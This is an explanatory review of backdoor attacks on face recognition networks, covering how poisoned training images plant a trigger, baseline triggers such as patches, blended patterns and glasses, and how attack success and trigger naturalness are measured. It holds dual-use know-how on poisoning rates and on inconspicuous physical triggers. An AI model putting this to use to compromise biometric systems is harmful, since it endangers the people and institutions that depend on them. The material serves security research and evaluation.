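# Naturalness and effectiveness of backdoor triggers in face recognition

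## What is a backdoor trigger in a face recognition system?

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces to identify people. Border agencies use it to check passports, banks use it to let customers into their apps, and some companies use it in place of door badges. The software uses a neural network, a program controlled by a large set of adjustable numbers (its parameters), which developers set by training it on labelled photographs. An attacker who can interfere with that training can plant a backdoor. The backdoored model still identifies people correctly in ordinary photographs, but whenever an image contains a certain feature (the trigger), it identifies the person as someone the attacker chose (the target identity).

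A trigger may be a bright square in the corner of the image, a faint pattern across the whole picture, or something a person wears. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) worked on detecting networks whose triggers are objects such as green sunglasses or a red hat. Researchers judge a trigger by its effectiveness (whether it works reliably and leaves normal recognition intact) and its naturalness (whether an image with the trigger looks ordinary).

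### How a face recognition model works

Face recognition covers two tasks. *SphereFace* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2017) defines identification as assigning a face to one identity among many, and verification as determining whether two faces belong to the same person. A phone that unlocks for its owner performs verification, since it compares one face with a single stored image or a small set of them, while a system that searches a database of known people performs identification. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) calls verification the 1:1 problem and identification the 1:N problem.

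In closed-set recognition, everyone the system has to recognise appears in the training photographs. The model can therefore be a classifier with one output for each person, and the highest output gives the answer. In open-set recognition, the people are usually not in the training photographs, so the model has no output for them. Instead, it turns each face into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face, and the system compares embeddings. Identification then becomes a series of verifications, one against each enrolled person. An operator can enrol a new person by storing one more embedding, without retraining the model.

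Developers still often train open-set models as classifiers. *ArcFace* (2018) distinguishes this approach from methods that learn the embedding directly. *LVFace* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a recent type of network as a classifier. The model maps each photograph to an embedding, a vector of length one, and each person in the training set has a centre, also a vector. Training moves the embedding towards the right person's centre and away from the others, with closeness measured by the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The loss (the penalty that training reduces) includes a margin, which requires an embedding to be closer to its own centre than to any other by a set amount. Without the margin, a classifier separates the people in its training set but does not group photographs of each new person tightly enough. *SphereFace Revived* (2021) describes this as a mismatch between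 closed-set training and open-set use.

A backdoor trigger in a closed-set classifier has to make one existing output the highest, while in an open-set system it has to move an embedding close enough to a stored one, which may belong to someone who was not in the training data. Voth, Dane and colleagues point out in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* (2025) that earlier backdoor research dealt mainly with closed-set classifiers, although practical applications commonly use open-set systems.

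### How poisoning plants the association

In the most common attack, the attacker adds images to the training set. The attacker takes photographs of various people, puts the same trigger into each, and labels all of them as the target identity. These are the poisoned images. The developer, unaware of them, trains the model in the usual way. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write what the training then minimises as a sum of two terms:

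$$\min_{\theta}\; \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, x_i, y_i)}_{\text{clean loss}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(\theta, x'_j, y_t)}_{\text{attack loss}}$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. The training set holds n clean images and m poisoned images, so the poisoning rate is m/(n + m). Each clean image x_i has its correct label y_i, and every poisoned image x'_j has the same label y_t, that of the target identity. The function ℓ is the loss on a single image. Wenger and colleagues use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the stated label. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

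The developer's software adjusts θ to fit all the labelled images, without distinguishing the two terms. The poisoned images show different people under one name but share the trigger, so the model can reduce the second term by linking the trigger to the target identity. It can do this and keep what it has learned from the clean images, because they do not contain the trigger. When Wenger and colleagues trained a model with a glasses trigger at a poisoning rate of 25%, the clean loss fell along much the same curve as in a model without a backdoor, so a developer who watched only that curve would not have noticed the attack.

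Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, compare a backdoored network to two networks side by side. One recognises the input, the other only detects the trigger, and a final step overrides the first when the second detects the trigger. The attacker cannot add a second network, because the user fixes the architecture, so a single network has to do both jobs. Gu and colleagues found traces of this division in models they had poisoned. In a traffic sign model, some groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present.

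### Backdoors and neighbouring attacks

An adversarial example also makes a model give a wrong answer, but it doesn't interfere with training. The attacker starts with an honestly trained model and computes a change to the input that the model mishandles. Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to bugs in a non-malicious model, whereas a backdoor is a fault that somebody put there. A backdoor attacker can therefore choose the trigger freely and make the model respond to it, while an attacker using adversarial examples is limited to changes that exploit the model's weaknesses. In a third kind of attack, the presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera a fake face. *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021) treats presentation attacks separately from both backdoors and adversarial examples.

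Triggers may be digital or physical. An attacker adds a digital trigger to the image file, which requires access to the software between the camera and the model at the moment of use. Wenger and colleagues consider that a strong assumption. A physical trigger is an object in front of the camera. It needs no such access, but its appearance changes with angle and light. *Trembling triggers* (2020) reports that researchers had tested successful face backdoors with identical triggers in training and in use, although the practical danger depends on how much variation the backdoor tolerates.

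In a false-label attack, which Wenger and colleagues call "dirty label", a photograph of one person carries another person's name, and anyone who compares the two can see the error. A clean-label attack leaves every label correct. Some clean-label attacks use no trigger. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used correctly labelled images to make a model misclassify one particular test image. In a clean-label backdoor attack, the trigger appears on pictures that belong to the target class. This is harder for the attacker because the model can already learn those pictures from the face and relies less on the trigger. *Wicked Oddities* studies an attacker who supplies data for the target class alone and knows nothing about the other classes, using face recognition as the example.

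### Two baselines: the patch and the blended pattern

Most later papers compare their triggers with two simple ones from 2017. The first is a small fixed patch, usually called BadNets after the paper by Gu and colleagues. They first tested it on handwritten digits, using either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. When the trigger was the single pixel and the attacker chose one wrong digit as the target, the poisoned models gave that digit on at least 99.91% of images with the trigger, and their error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

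The researchers had checked that this corner is dark in every ordinary digit, so nothing else could set off the backdoor. In a harder test on traffic signs, they used a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. All three models classified more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% without a backdoor and between 87.1% and 90.2% with one. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow note stuck on it, and the model classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. None of these experiments involved faces. The patch became a baseline for face recognition because it is simple and effective, although it is conspicuous.

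The second baseline spreads the trigger over the whole picture. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mix each pixel of a photograph x with the corresponding pixel of a pattern k:

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)\,x$$

The blend ratio α ranges from 0, which leaves the photograph unchanged, to 1, which leaves only the pattern. The two patterns were a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise. A larger α makes the trigger more effective but easier to see, and *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* (2024) describes the ratio as a way to balance effectiveness against visibility.

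With 115 poisoned images that carried the cartoon at a blend ratio of 0.02, the attack succeeded on 37% of test images blended at 0.1 and on 83% of those blended at 0.2. With 577 poisoned images, those rates rose to 93% and nearly 100%, so an attacker can make up for a fainter trigger by poisoning more images. At a ratio of 0.2, the cartoon shows up like a watermark, while the noise is still hard to notice. But the noise was also harder for the model to learn. With 115 images poisoned at 0.2, the success rate was under 2% on test images blended at 0.1, and it reached 97% only when the test images carried the noise at 0.5.

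### Glasses as a trigger: the experiments of 2017

Chen and colleagues were the first to show that an attacker can plant a backdoor with a small number of images, without knowing the model or its training data. They tested two strategies on a dataset of about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people, taken from YouTube videos.

The key to a backdoor can be a single photograph, for instance of the attacker. Chen and colleagues made five slightly noisy copies of one photograph, labelled them as the target identity and added them to the training set. In all ten repetitions, the model then identified the original photograph and 20 new noisy copies as the target. Its accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% for a clean model. Because the test images were near-duplicates of the training images, the experiment shows that a model can memorise one picture under a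 wrong name, but not that the same person would pass as the target in a new photograph.

The second strategy uses a pattern that can go on any face, and later researchers took their idea of a trigger from it. Besides the blended patterns, Chen and colleagues pasted pictures of either black-framed glasses or purple sunglasses onto faces. At medium size, 57 poisoned images gave a success rate of around 90% for either pair, which is the source of the often repeated figure of about 50 images. Different glasses did not set off the backdoor.

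The 57 poisoned images are roughly one in ten thousand of the dataset, but they would make up about a tenth of the training images labelled with the target's name if the target had an average number of pictures. The dataset has on average fewer than 470 pictures per person, and the training procedure drew 90 for each person in every round, regardless of how many that person had.

In a variation that bears more directly on naturalness, Chen and colleagues blended the glasses into the training images at a ratio of 0.2, so that anyone checking the data would hardly see them, and used them at full strength in the test. With medium or large purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images still gave an attack success rate above 90%. With the large black frames, the same number gave 7.25%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses cover more of the area around the eyes and so give the model more to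 learn from. With 577 poisoned images, every pair exceeded 90%. Their only evidence that the faint glasses are hard to notice is a set of example pictures.

They also tested the attack with a camera, which makes their work a partial exception to the complaint in *Trembling triggers*. Five friends posed at five angles wearing real sunglasses and real reading glasses. Each person's five photographs were tested in turn, with the training set containing the other four people's photographs in the glasses and digitally edited images. With sunglasses, the attack reached 100% success for two of the five people after 40 poisoned images, but stayed below 100% for the others even after 200. Reading glasses worked less well, though after 80 poisoned images the attack succeeded on at least one photograph of every person. Each rate comes from only five photographs, so a single photograph changes it by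 20 percentage points. The test does support the idea that ordinary glasses, the same pair for everyone, can work as a trigger when photographed. Earlier adversarial glasses by Sharif and colleagues had to be specially made for each wearer.

### What a trigger on a face has to achieve

*Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) describes finding a trigger that is both effective and natural as one of the main difficulties of a practical attack. "Natural" has several meanings in this literature, but triggers need to be natural because someone may look through the training images or stand next to the camera. Fading the glasses in the training data helps only against someone looking through the images. A person at the camera can thwart even a trigger that is an ordinary object. The project page *Poison Frogs! Targeted Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*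 notes that staff at a security gate can ask people to take off their hats and sunglasses.

Naturalness and effectiveness are both harder to achieve on faces than on digits or road signs. *MakeupAttack* (Sun, Jing and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why attacks that do well on other images are weaker on faces. First, people are very good at reading faces and notice small alterations, so a trigger is more likely to look unnatural. Second, photographs of one person vary a great deal in light, pose, expression and sharpness, and a model may fail to pick up a small trigger amid that variation. Third, faces resemble one another, so the model has to draw fine distinctions, and poisoning can disturb these and make the model less accurate on ordinary images.

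If a model doesn't respond to a trigger, an attacker can make the trigger stronger, but people soon notice a stronger mark on a face. Sunglasses partly avoid this problem because they change a large part of the face in a way that people are used to seeing.

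## How is the effectiveness of a trigger measured?

Researchers judge a trigger's effectiveness by two percentages, one from test images that carry the trigger and one from ordinary test images. Take a closed-set classifier f, which gives each image x one name, f(x). The attack success rate (ASR) and the benign accuracy (BA) are then

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|\{x \in D_{nt} : f(T(x)) = y_t\}|}{|D_{nt}|} \qquad\qquad \text{BA} = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in D : f(x) = y\}|}{|D|}$$

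The operation T adds the trigger, and y_t is the target identity. D_nt contains test images of everyone except the target, and D contains ordinary test images x with their correct names y. The first formula follows *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026), a paper on attacks with deliberately reduced success rates.

Suppose a model is trained to recognize ten people, and the test set has 20 ordinary photographs and 20 with the trigger for each person. If the model identifies 196 of the 200 ordinary photographs correctly, its benign accuracy is 98%. The attack success rate excludes the target's own 20 photographs with the trigger, leaving 180. If the model identifies 153 of these as the target, the rate is 85%.

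Of the other 27 photographs, the model might still recognise the right person in nine and name some third person in 18. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the share of correct names separately in its classification tests and calls it robust accuracy (here 5%). The distinction is useful for physical triggers because a large object can hide a face and cause an error without making the model name the target.

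Benign accuracy is meaningful only when compared with the accuracy of a clean model trained on the same data. Sun and colleagues trained three clean networks on the smaller of their two datasets, which reached accuracies of 92.4%, 89.2% and 85.5%. A backdoored model's benign accuracy of 85.25% would be almost no loss for the third network, but a loss of about seven points for the first. Average accuracy can also hide a failure to recognise one person. With 62 people and the same number of test photographs of each, a model that never recognised the target would lose only 1.6 points.

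Measuring a trigger's effectiveness requires both the attack success rate and benign accuracy. One network that Wenger and colleagues tested with earrings as the trigger had an attack success rate of 85%, but its benign accuracy fell from 100% to 63%, so a developer would be unlikely to deploy it.

### What a clean model scores

Some researchers leave the target's own photographs in the test, which raises every model's score because correct identifications of the target count as successful attacks. In the ten-person test by Wenger and colleagues, clean models that recognised 99–100% of ordinary photographs had an "attack success rate" of about 10%, because a tenth of the photographs showed the target.

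If the target's photographs make up a share q of the test and the model gets all of them right, the corrected rate is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{reported rate} - q}{1 - q}$$

With q = 10%, the correction lowers a reported 98% to 97.8% and a reported 19% to 10%, so it matters mainly for weak triggers. It also matters less in larger groups, because q is only 1.6% with 62 people and 0.4% with 270.

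A trigger can also confuse a model that has no backdoor, for instance by covering the eyes. *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) checks for this with the "ASR-Baseline", the share of images with the trigger that a clean model assigns to the target. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case in *SoK*. They tested a face mask with a pattern designed to fool clean models, and a clean model matched 97.1% of the pairs of different people who wore it. A model with a backdoor that used the same kind of mask as its trigger matched 97.9%. Without the clean model's result, a reader would attribute to the backdoor an effect that came almost entirely from the mask.

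The floor may be higher still in verification, where the model judges pairs of photographs. Wang and colleagues used a standard test with 3,000 pairs that show the same person and 3,000 that show different people. They don't list a clean model's success rate for comparison, but their two weakest attacks scored 48.9% and 49.1%, and both stayed near 48% after the researchers printed and rephotographed the images. Because the two triggers are unrelated and both scored close to one half, these rates seem to reflect a floor rather than partial success. Such a floor would arise if same-person pairs counted as successes whenever the model matched them. If the floor is 49%, the 84.8% that Wang and colleagues report for a simple patch corresponds to about 70% on the corrected scale.

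### Poisoning rate, number of people and choice of target

The main studies trained their models under very different conditions. The last column of this table shows how many poisoned images were labeled as the target for each genuine photograph of the target, assuming the target had an average number of photographs.

| Study | People | Clean training photographs (approx.) | Poisoning rate | Poisoned per genuine photograph |
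|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenger and colleagues | 10 | 430 | 25% | 3 |
| Sun and colleagues, smaller set | 62 | up to 4,500 | 10% | 6 |
| Sun and colleagues, larger set | 270 | up to 135,000 | 10% | 27 |
| Wang and colleagues | 10,575 | 500,000 | 1% | 106 |
| Chen and colleagues, 57 images | 1,283 | 600,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |

Ranking the experiments by poisoning rate alone is misleading. The 1% used by Wang and colleagues is far lower than 25%, but it amounts to about 5,000 images under one name in a dataset that averages 47 photographs per person. When an attacker relabels existing photographs in a balanced dataset, the last column is roughly the poisoning rate multiplied by the number of people. A developer who counted the photographs under each name would notice the target at once in most of these experiments. Only the 57 images used by Chen and colleagues would easily go unnoticed. Le Roux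 and colleagues recommend limiting the number of photographs per person, which would rule out several of these settings.

The success rate can fall abruptly as the poisoning rate decreases. Le Roux and colleagues trained one open-set model repeatedly with a small patch as the trigger, lowering the poisoning rate step by step from 5%. At 0.05%, the attack still succeeded on at least 99.5% of pairs in each of seven test sets. At 0.01%, it succeeded on between 0.4% and 4.2%. They attribute the drop to the longer gaps between poisoned images during training, which adjusts the model after each batch of 1,024 images. At a rate of 0.05%, about every second batch contains a poisoned image, while at 0.01% only one batch in ten does, and the model seems to forget the trigger in between.

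This limit depends on the set-up, since the glasses used by Chen and colleagues worked at about the same poisoning rate. Their trigger covered more of the face, and they used a different network and training procedure. The comparison therefore does not isolate one cause, but it does show that the poisoning rate needed is not the same for every backdoor.

Small differences between such results deserve little weight. In the series by Le Roux and colleagues, a poisoning rate of 0.1% gave attack success rates between 96.1% and 99.3%, slightly lower than those at half that poisoning rate. More poisoning should not make a trigger weaker, so a gap of two or three percentage points probably reflects chance differences between training runs.

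Wenger and colleagues also tested an attacker who controls only part of the data. They added their ten volunteers to a dataset of 65 public figures, poisoned a quarter of the volunteers' photographs and chose targets among the public figures. Sunglasses still succeeded every time, but the success rate of white tape fell from 98% to 68%. This drop can't be attributed to any one change, because the number of people, the share of poisoned images and the kind of target all changed at once. In a further test with up to 500 people, sunglasses and a bandana stayed above 95%, although the researchers also retrained more of the network.

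The choice of target can also matter, because some people's faces may lie closer to those of the other people in the data. Wenger and colleagues trained a separate model for each of their ten possible targets and reported the average and the spread. With white tape on one network, the average was 81% and the standard deviation was 8 points, so a study with a single target could easily have reported 73% or 89%. Sun and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each used one target for all their face experiments.

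### Matches and thresholds

When an open-set system compares two embeddings, it computes their similarity s and declares a match if s reaches a threshold τ. Two error rates take the place of accuracy:

$$\text{FMR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{different-person pairs with } s \ge \tau}{\text{all different-person pairs}} \qquad \text{FNMR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{same-person pairs with } s < \tau}{\text{all same-person pairs}}$$

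The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts as matches. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Some papers call these the false acceptance and false rejection rates. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR but raises the FNMR, so operators usually choose a tolerable FMR, such as one in 1,000, and set the threshold to achieve it.

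A backdoor succeeds when its trigger causes a false match, so the success rate also depends on the threshold. Suppose that similarities are normally distributed. Ordinary pairs of different people average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.10, pairs of the same person average 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.12, and pairs affected by the trigger average 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.10. These invented values give the following results.

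| Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 1% | 0.1% | 95% |
| 0.36 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 82% |
| 0.42 | 0.01% | 2.9% | 61% |

The model and the trigger are the same in all three rows. An author who reported only the first row would call the attack highly reliable, but a bank that used the third setting would stop about two in five attempts. Researchers who report a success rate for an open-set system therefore also need to report the false match rate at which they measured it.

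The test must also include enough pairs of different people to set the threshold. Wang and colleagues used 3,000 such pairs, so a false match rate of one in 10,000 would produce an average of 0.3 false matches, too few to measure. Le Roux and colleagues compared 2,048 faces of 256 people with one another, which gave 2,088,960 pairs of different people and an expected 209 false matches at the same rate.

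Measurements also differ in whether one or both faces in the pair carry the trigger. In the main scenario of Le Roux and colleagues, an accomplice enrols while wearing the trigger, and the attacker later wears the same trigger to pass as the accomplice. They measure success as the false match rate between different people who both carry the trigger. In a harder scenario, called a master face attack, only the attacker wears the trigger and has to match people who enrolled normally.

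Attack success rate can mean how often a face with the trigger matches other people's faces without it, or how often two people's faces match when both carry the trigger. The two rates can differ widely. When Le Roux and colleagues trained models for the master face attack, in which only one face carries the trigger, the success rate never exceeded 15.2%. When both faces carried it, the rate was between 95.5% and 100% for those of the models trained on shuffled labels. These models placed faces with the trigger close together in embedding space, but not close to other faces. Neither rate is comparable with a closed-set success rate, and Voth and colleagues found that attacks that work on closed-set classifiers do poorly in open-set recognition.

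### When is a trigger reliable?

Chen and colleagues give "above 90%" as an example of a high success rate, while Sun and colleagues mark every result below 70% as a failed attack. These cut-offs are conventions, and a lower rate may still be useful to an attacker. Someone with a 30% chance at each of three independent attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, of getting in. But the attempts may not be independent. An average of 70% can mean that the trigger works on most photographs of everybody, or that it always works for seven people in ten and never for the other three, who would gain nothing by trying again. *Low-ASR Backdoors* notes that the emphasis on high success rates has also shaped how researchers design and test defences, which is a reason not to treat everything under a cut-off as harmless.

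Averages across networks also hide large differences. In Sun and colleagues' smaller dataset, one invisible trigger succeeded on 64%, 99% and 11% of images, depending on the network. By their cut-off, the trigger is excellent on the second network and fails on the other two. An attacker who poisons data without knowing which network the developer will use should care more about the lowest figure than the 58% average.

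Camera conditions are another source of variation. Wenger and colleagues blurred, compressed and added noise to their test photographs, and found that sunglasses and a bandana still had high success rates even when ordinary recognition became noticeably less accurate. They also took their training photographs with one phone and filmed volunteers with another in new surroundings, where the bandana succeeded on 95% of the video stills. The model had already been trained on these volunteers' faces, so the test did not measure whether the trigger works on new people.

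Other triggers work less well in real photographs. Le Roux and colleagues used a beige sticky note that worked every time in edited images. In real photographs, it worked on about 70% of pairs taken on the same day and about 20% of pairs taken on different days. The test used little more than 50 pairs of faces for each day. With 50 independent pairs, a rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The real margin is probably wider, because the pairs came from only ten people and so are not independent. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop to 20%, but both percentages are rough.

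Researchers who test a trigger under poor conditions also need to measure benign accuracy under those conditions. When Wang and colleagues printed their test images and photographed the prints, the patch's success rate fell from 84.8% to 58.1%, but the same model's accuracy on ordinary pairs also fell, from 95.4% to 83.2%. The patch may have succeeded less often partly because the photographed prints were harder to recognise in general.

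Even when a trigger always activates its backdoor, other objects may activate it unintentionally. Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers in 26 common accessories, such as hats, scarves and headbands, and tested the pictures on models with a bandana backdoor. More than half of the accessories activated the backdoor more than half of the time. In the main experiment, a model with this trigger still had a benign accuracy of 100%, because that test used the volunteers' ordinary photographs. A separate false activation rate, measured on objects that resemble the trigger, would reveal the problem.

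## How is the naturalness of a trigger judged?

Researchers calculate attack success rates in much the same way, but they have no standard measure of naturalness and do not agree on what the word means. One paper calls a trigger natural because it suits the rest of the picture, another because an attacker can produce it with a lamp. Some papers use "stealthy" or "imperceptible" for the same qualities, so readers have to check each paper's definition before comparing claims.

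### Four meanings of "natural"

Some authors call a trigger natural if it is nearly invisible, so that the image with the trigger is close to its clean original. Sun and colleagues list this among their goals as stealthiness, which requires poisoned images to be few and to show only "subtle modifications". A faint noise pattern meets this standard, unlike a pair of sunglasses.

Others call a trigger natural if the image looks plausible on its own. Wang and colleagues object that stealthiness means invisibility in most earlier attacks, although nobody who inspects poisoned images has the clean originals for comparison. They want the trigger to be a recognisable object that fits its surroundings. A red flower beside a dog changes many pixels, but a viewer who hasn't seen the original photograph has no reason to suspect it. A trigger can be large by this standard, which also helps it survive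 blurring and compression.

*Light Can Hack Your Face!* calls a trigger natural if an attacker can easily produce it in the physical world. Raj and colleagues also pair "natural" with "physically realizable" when they discuss triggers such as a particular pair of sunglasses. This criterion alone doesn't address how a trigger looks to an observer. Wang and colleagues, for example, tested the patch trigger in front of a camera by attaching a piece of paper with a chessboard pattern to volunteers' faces. That trigger is easy to produce but would be obvious to anyone nearby.

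In the last sense, a trigger is natural if detection software does not flag it. Sun and colleagues include this in their definition, which requires a trigger to be imperceptible to "both human visual perception and detection systems". But people look at the image, while many detectors examine how the model responds to it. Software may therefore detect a pattern that no person can see, or miss a strange hat that a guard would question. If one criterion covers both, readers can easily mistake success against software for evidence that people would not notice the trigger.

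### A trigger made of light

The lighting attack in *Light Can Hack Your Face!* shows how widely these meanings can differ. Many phone cameras have a rolling shutter, which records the picture line by line instead of all at once. If an LED lamp switches on and off very quickly, some lines record light and others darkness, so the photograph has stripes. Shifting the timing of the lamp's different colours makes the stripes coloured. The researchers chose this pattern because the first layer of a face recognition network responds mainly to edges and colours, whichever network the developer uses.

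The attacker installs the lamp where the victim will enrol. The victim's enrolment photograph then shows the stripes but is labelled with the victim's correct name, which makes this a clean-label attack. Later the attacker stands under similar light and tries to pass as the victim. The researchers chose the stripes with an evolutionary search, which tries many settings and refines the most successful ones. The search needs only the model's outputs, not its parameters or training data.

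In the best results, the attack succeeded in 88% of cases in simulation. With real lamps and two phones, it succeeded in at most 40% of cases when the attacker had up to three attempts. If the attempts were independent, that would mean a success rate of about 16% per attempt.

In one version, the operator retrains the model with the striped photograph. In another, for verification, the operator does not retrain the model, and the attack relies on the attacker having the same stripes as in the stored photograph. This version does not plant a backdoor in the model, since the model's parameters never change.

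The flicker is too fast for people in the room to see, but it leaves stripes in the photograph that someone who opens the file may notice. A faint pattern added to the image file is hard to see in the file and is not present in the room at all. A claim that a trigger is natural therefore has to specify whether the observer is looking at the file or at the person.

### Measures that compare an image with its original

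The cheapest tests need no human judges. They compare the image with the trigger to its clean original and return a number. The simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends on the mean squared error (MSE). With N pixel values between 0 and 1, x for the original and x′ for the altered image,

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - x'_i)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{PSNR} = -10\,\log_{10}(\text{MSE})$$

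PSNR is in decibels (dB), and a higher value means a smaller difference. Every 10 dB corresponds to an error ten times smaller.

Sun and colleagues use a white square of 8 by 8 pixels as a trigger on images of 224 by 224 pixels. The square covers 64 of 50,176 pixels, or 0.13%. If it changes each of them by 0.6, the mean squared error is 0.0013 × 0.6², or about 0.00046, and the PSNR is about 33 dB. Sunglasses that cover a tenth of the image and change each covered pixel by 0.4 would give an error of 0.1 × 0.4² = 0.016 and a PSNR of about 18 dB. PSNR therefore rates the white square as far less noticeable than the sunglasses, although most people would find a white square on a face much odder.

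This is because PSNR averages the error over the whole picture, regardless of where it lies. Spread evenly, the white square's error would shift every pixel by about 0.02, or roughly five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Few people would notice that shift, but it would have the same PSNR as the square.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) is closer to the way people see. It slides a small window over both images and compares the average brightness, the contrast and the pattern of light and dark inside it:

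$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'} + c_1)(2\sigma_{xx'} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2 + c_2)}$$

Here μ is the mean brightness in the window, σ² the variance, σ_xx′ the covariance between the two images, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. The final score is the average over all window positions, so SSIM has the same weakness with small triggers. A window of 11 by 11 pixels overlaps the white square in at most 324 positions, fewer than 1% of the total. Even if SSIM were zero in all of them, the average would stay above 0.99. The sunglasses affect more than a tenth of the positions and would lower the average much more.

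LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the features that a trained neural network extracts from two images, rather than their pixels. It measures how much these features differ, using weights fitted to people's judgements of which images look alike. A lower value means a closer match. LPIPS is less sensitive than PSNR to changes that people tend to overlook, but it still measures distance from an original, so sunglasses count as a large change even when they look ordinary.

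Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, used an old illusion that shows the limits of pixel measures. Flipping the eyes and mouth in a photograph of an upright face makes the face look grotesque, but the distortion is hard to spot when the whole photograph is upside down. The PSNR between the original and altered photographs is the same in both orientations, because turning both upside down moves the pixels without changing the differences between them. Yet participants found the alteration far more unnatural in upright faces.

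Fukiage also compared human ratings with ten standard image measures, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, and with models that generate images. Fukiage added noise to a picture and recorded how badly a generative model predicted what was there. The best generative models matched the human ratings more closely than the standard measures did, with a correlation of up to 0.84 on faces. But this worked only after Fukiage subtracted the model's error on the original photograph, because the error on a single picture depends mostly on its content and complexity. So even this measure requires a clean copy of the picture, which an inspector doesn't have.

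### Image hashes in FaceHack

A perceptual hash reduces an image to a short string of bits so that software can find near-duplicates quickly. In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) used two such hashes to argue that people would not notice their triggers. Some triggers were filters from the photo-editing app FaceApp, and others were real facial expressions.

Both hashes start by converting the image to greyscale and shrinking it. pHash then breaks the small image down into coarse and fine patterns of light and dark and encodes them in 64 bits. dHash shrinks the image to nine columns and eight rows, and each bit records whether one cell is brighter than its neighbour. The similarity score is the share of the 64 bits that two images have in common. The number of differing bits in the table is calculated from this score.

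| Compared with the original photograph | pHash similarity | dHash similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Old-age filter | 93.75% (4 bits differ) | 92.18% (5) |
| Young-age filter | 96.87% (2) | 93.75% (4) |
| Makeup filter | 96.87% (2) | 95.31% (3) |
| Smile filter | 93.75% (4) | 93.75% (4) |
| Purple sunglasses | 84.37% (10) | 92.18% (5) |
| Another photograph of the same person | 53.12% (30) | 45.31% (35) |

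Sarkar and colleagues conclude from the scores above 90% that the filters are perceptually inconspicuous. The scores are less impressive than they look because two unrelated strings of bits agree in about half of their places by chance. The useful part of the scale therefore begins near 50%, which is also what another photograph of the same person scores. Every score corresponds to a whole number of bits, which an average over many photographs rarely would. This suggests that each score comes from a single pair of images.

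The hashes also discard much of what people notice. Neither registers colour, so purple and red lipstick of the same brightness produce the same hash. Small details also have little effect on them. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each dHash cell averages an area of about 25 by 28 pixels. A white square of 8 by 8 pixels within one cell can alter at most two bits, since the cell has only two neighbours in its row. Its dHash similarity would be at least 96.9%, higher than that of any FaceApp filter in the table, so this crude trigger would rank as the least perceptible.

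The old-age filter has the opposite problem. It adds wrinkles, changes the hair and alters 88% of the image, yet the original and the edited image still have similar hashes. Anyone who knows the person would notice the change at once. A stranger might well find the aged face ordinary, but the hash score is not evidence for that either, because it shows only that the two images are near-duplicates.

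Sarkar and colleagues give no scores for real expressions and assert that these triggers are "imperceptible by nature". A hash comparison would not have helped, because a photograph of someone really smiling has no clean version to compare it with. The assertion is convincing for a single picture of a smile, since people smile in photographs. It is less obvious for the other expressions in the study, such as narrowed eyes or arched eyebrows, if a person has to hold them in front of a border camera.

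### Asking people: the study with dogs

Sun and colleagues support their claim of naturalness with example images. They report no naturalness score or user study, and they use LPIPS only to train their makeup generator. They argue from the examples that the makeup does not stand out on men's faces and that a later version of the generator gives more natural results, partly because these look more like the originals. Readers can judge the pictures themselves, but the researchers chose which ones to show, and resemblance to the original again measures invisibility rather than naturalness.

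Wang and colleagues tested whether people could tell poisoned images from benign ones. Their trigger, called VSSC (visible, semantic, sample-specific and compatible), is an everyday object that an image generator inserts into each photograph in a form that suits the scene. After receiving an explanation of how the attacks work, 40 participants each judged 20 images per attack, ten poisoned and ten benign. The researchers report a fooling rate, which is the share of wrong answers averaged over poisoned and benign images, so guessing would give 50%.

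Converting their figures into the share of images that participants called poisoned makes the results easier to read:

| Trigger | Poisoned images flagged | Benign images flagged | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave pattern (SIG) | 99.0% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Blended cartoon | 98.0% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
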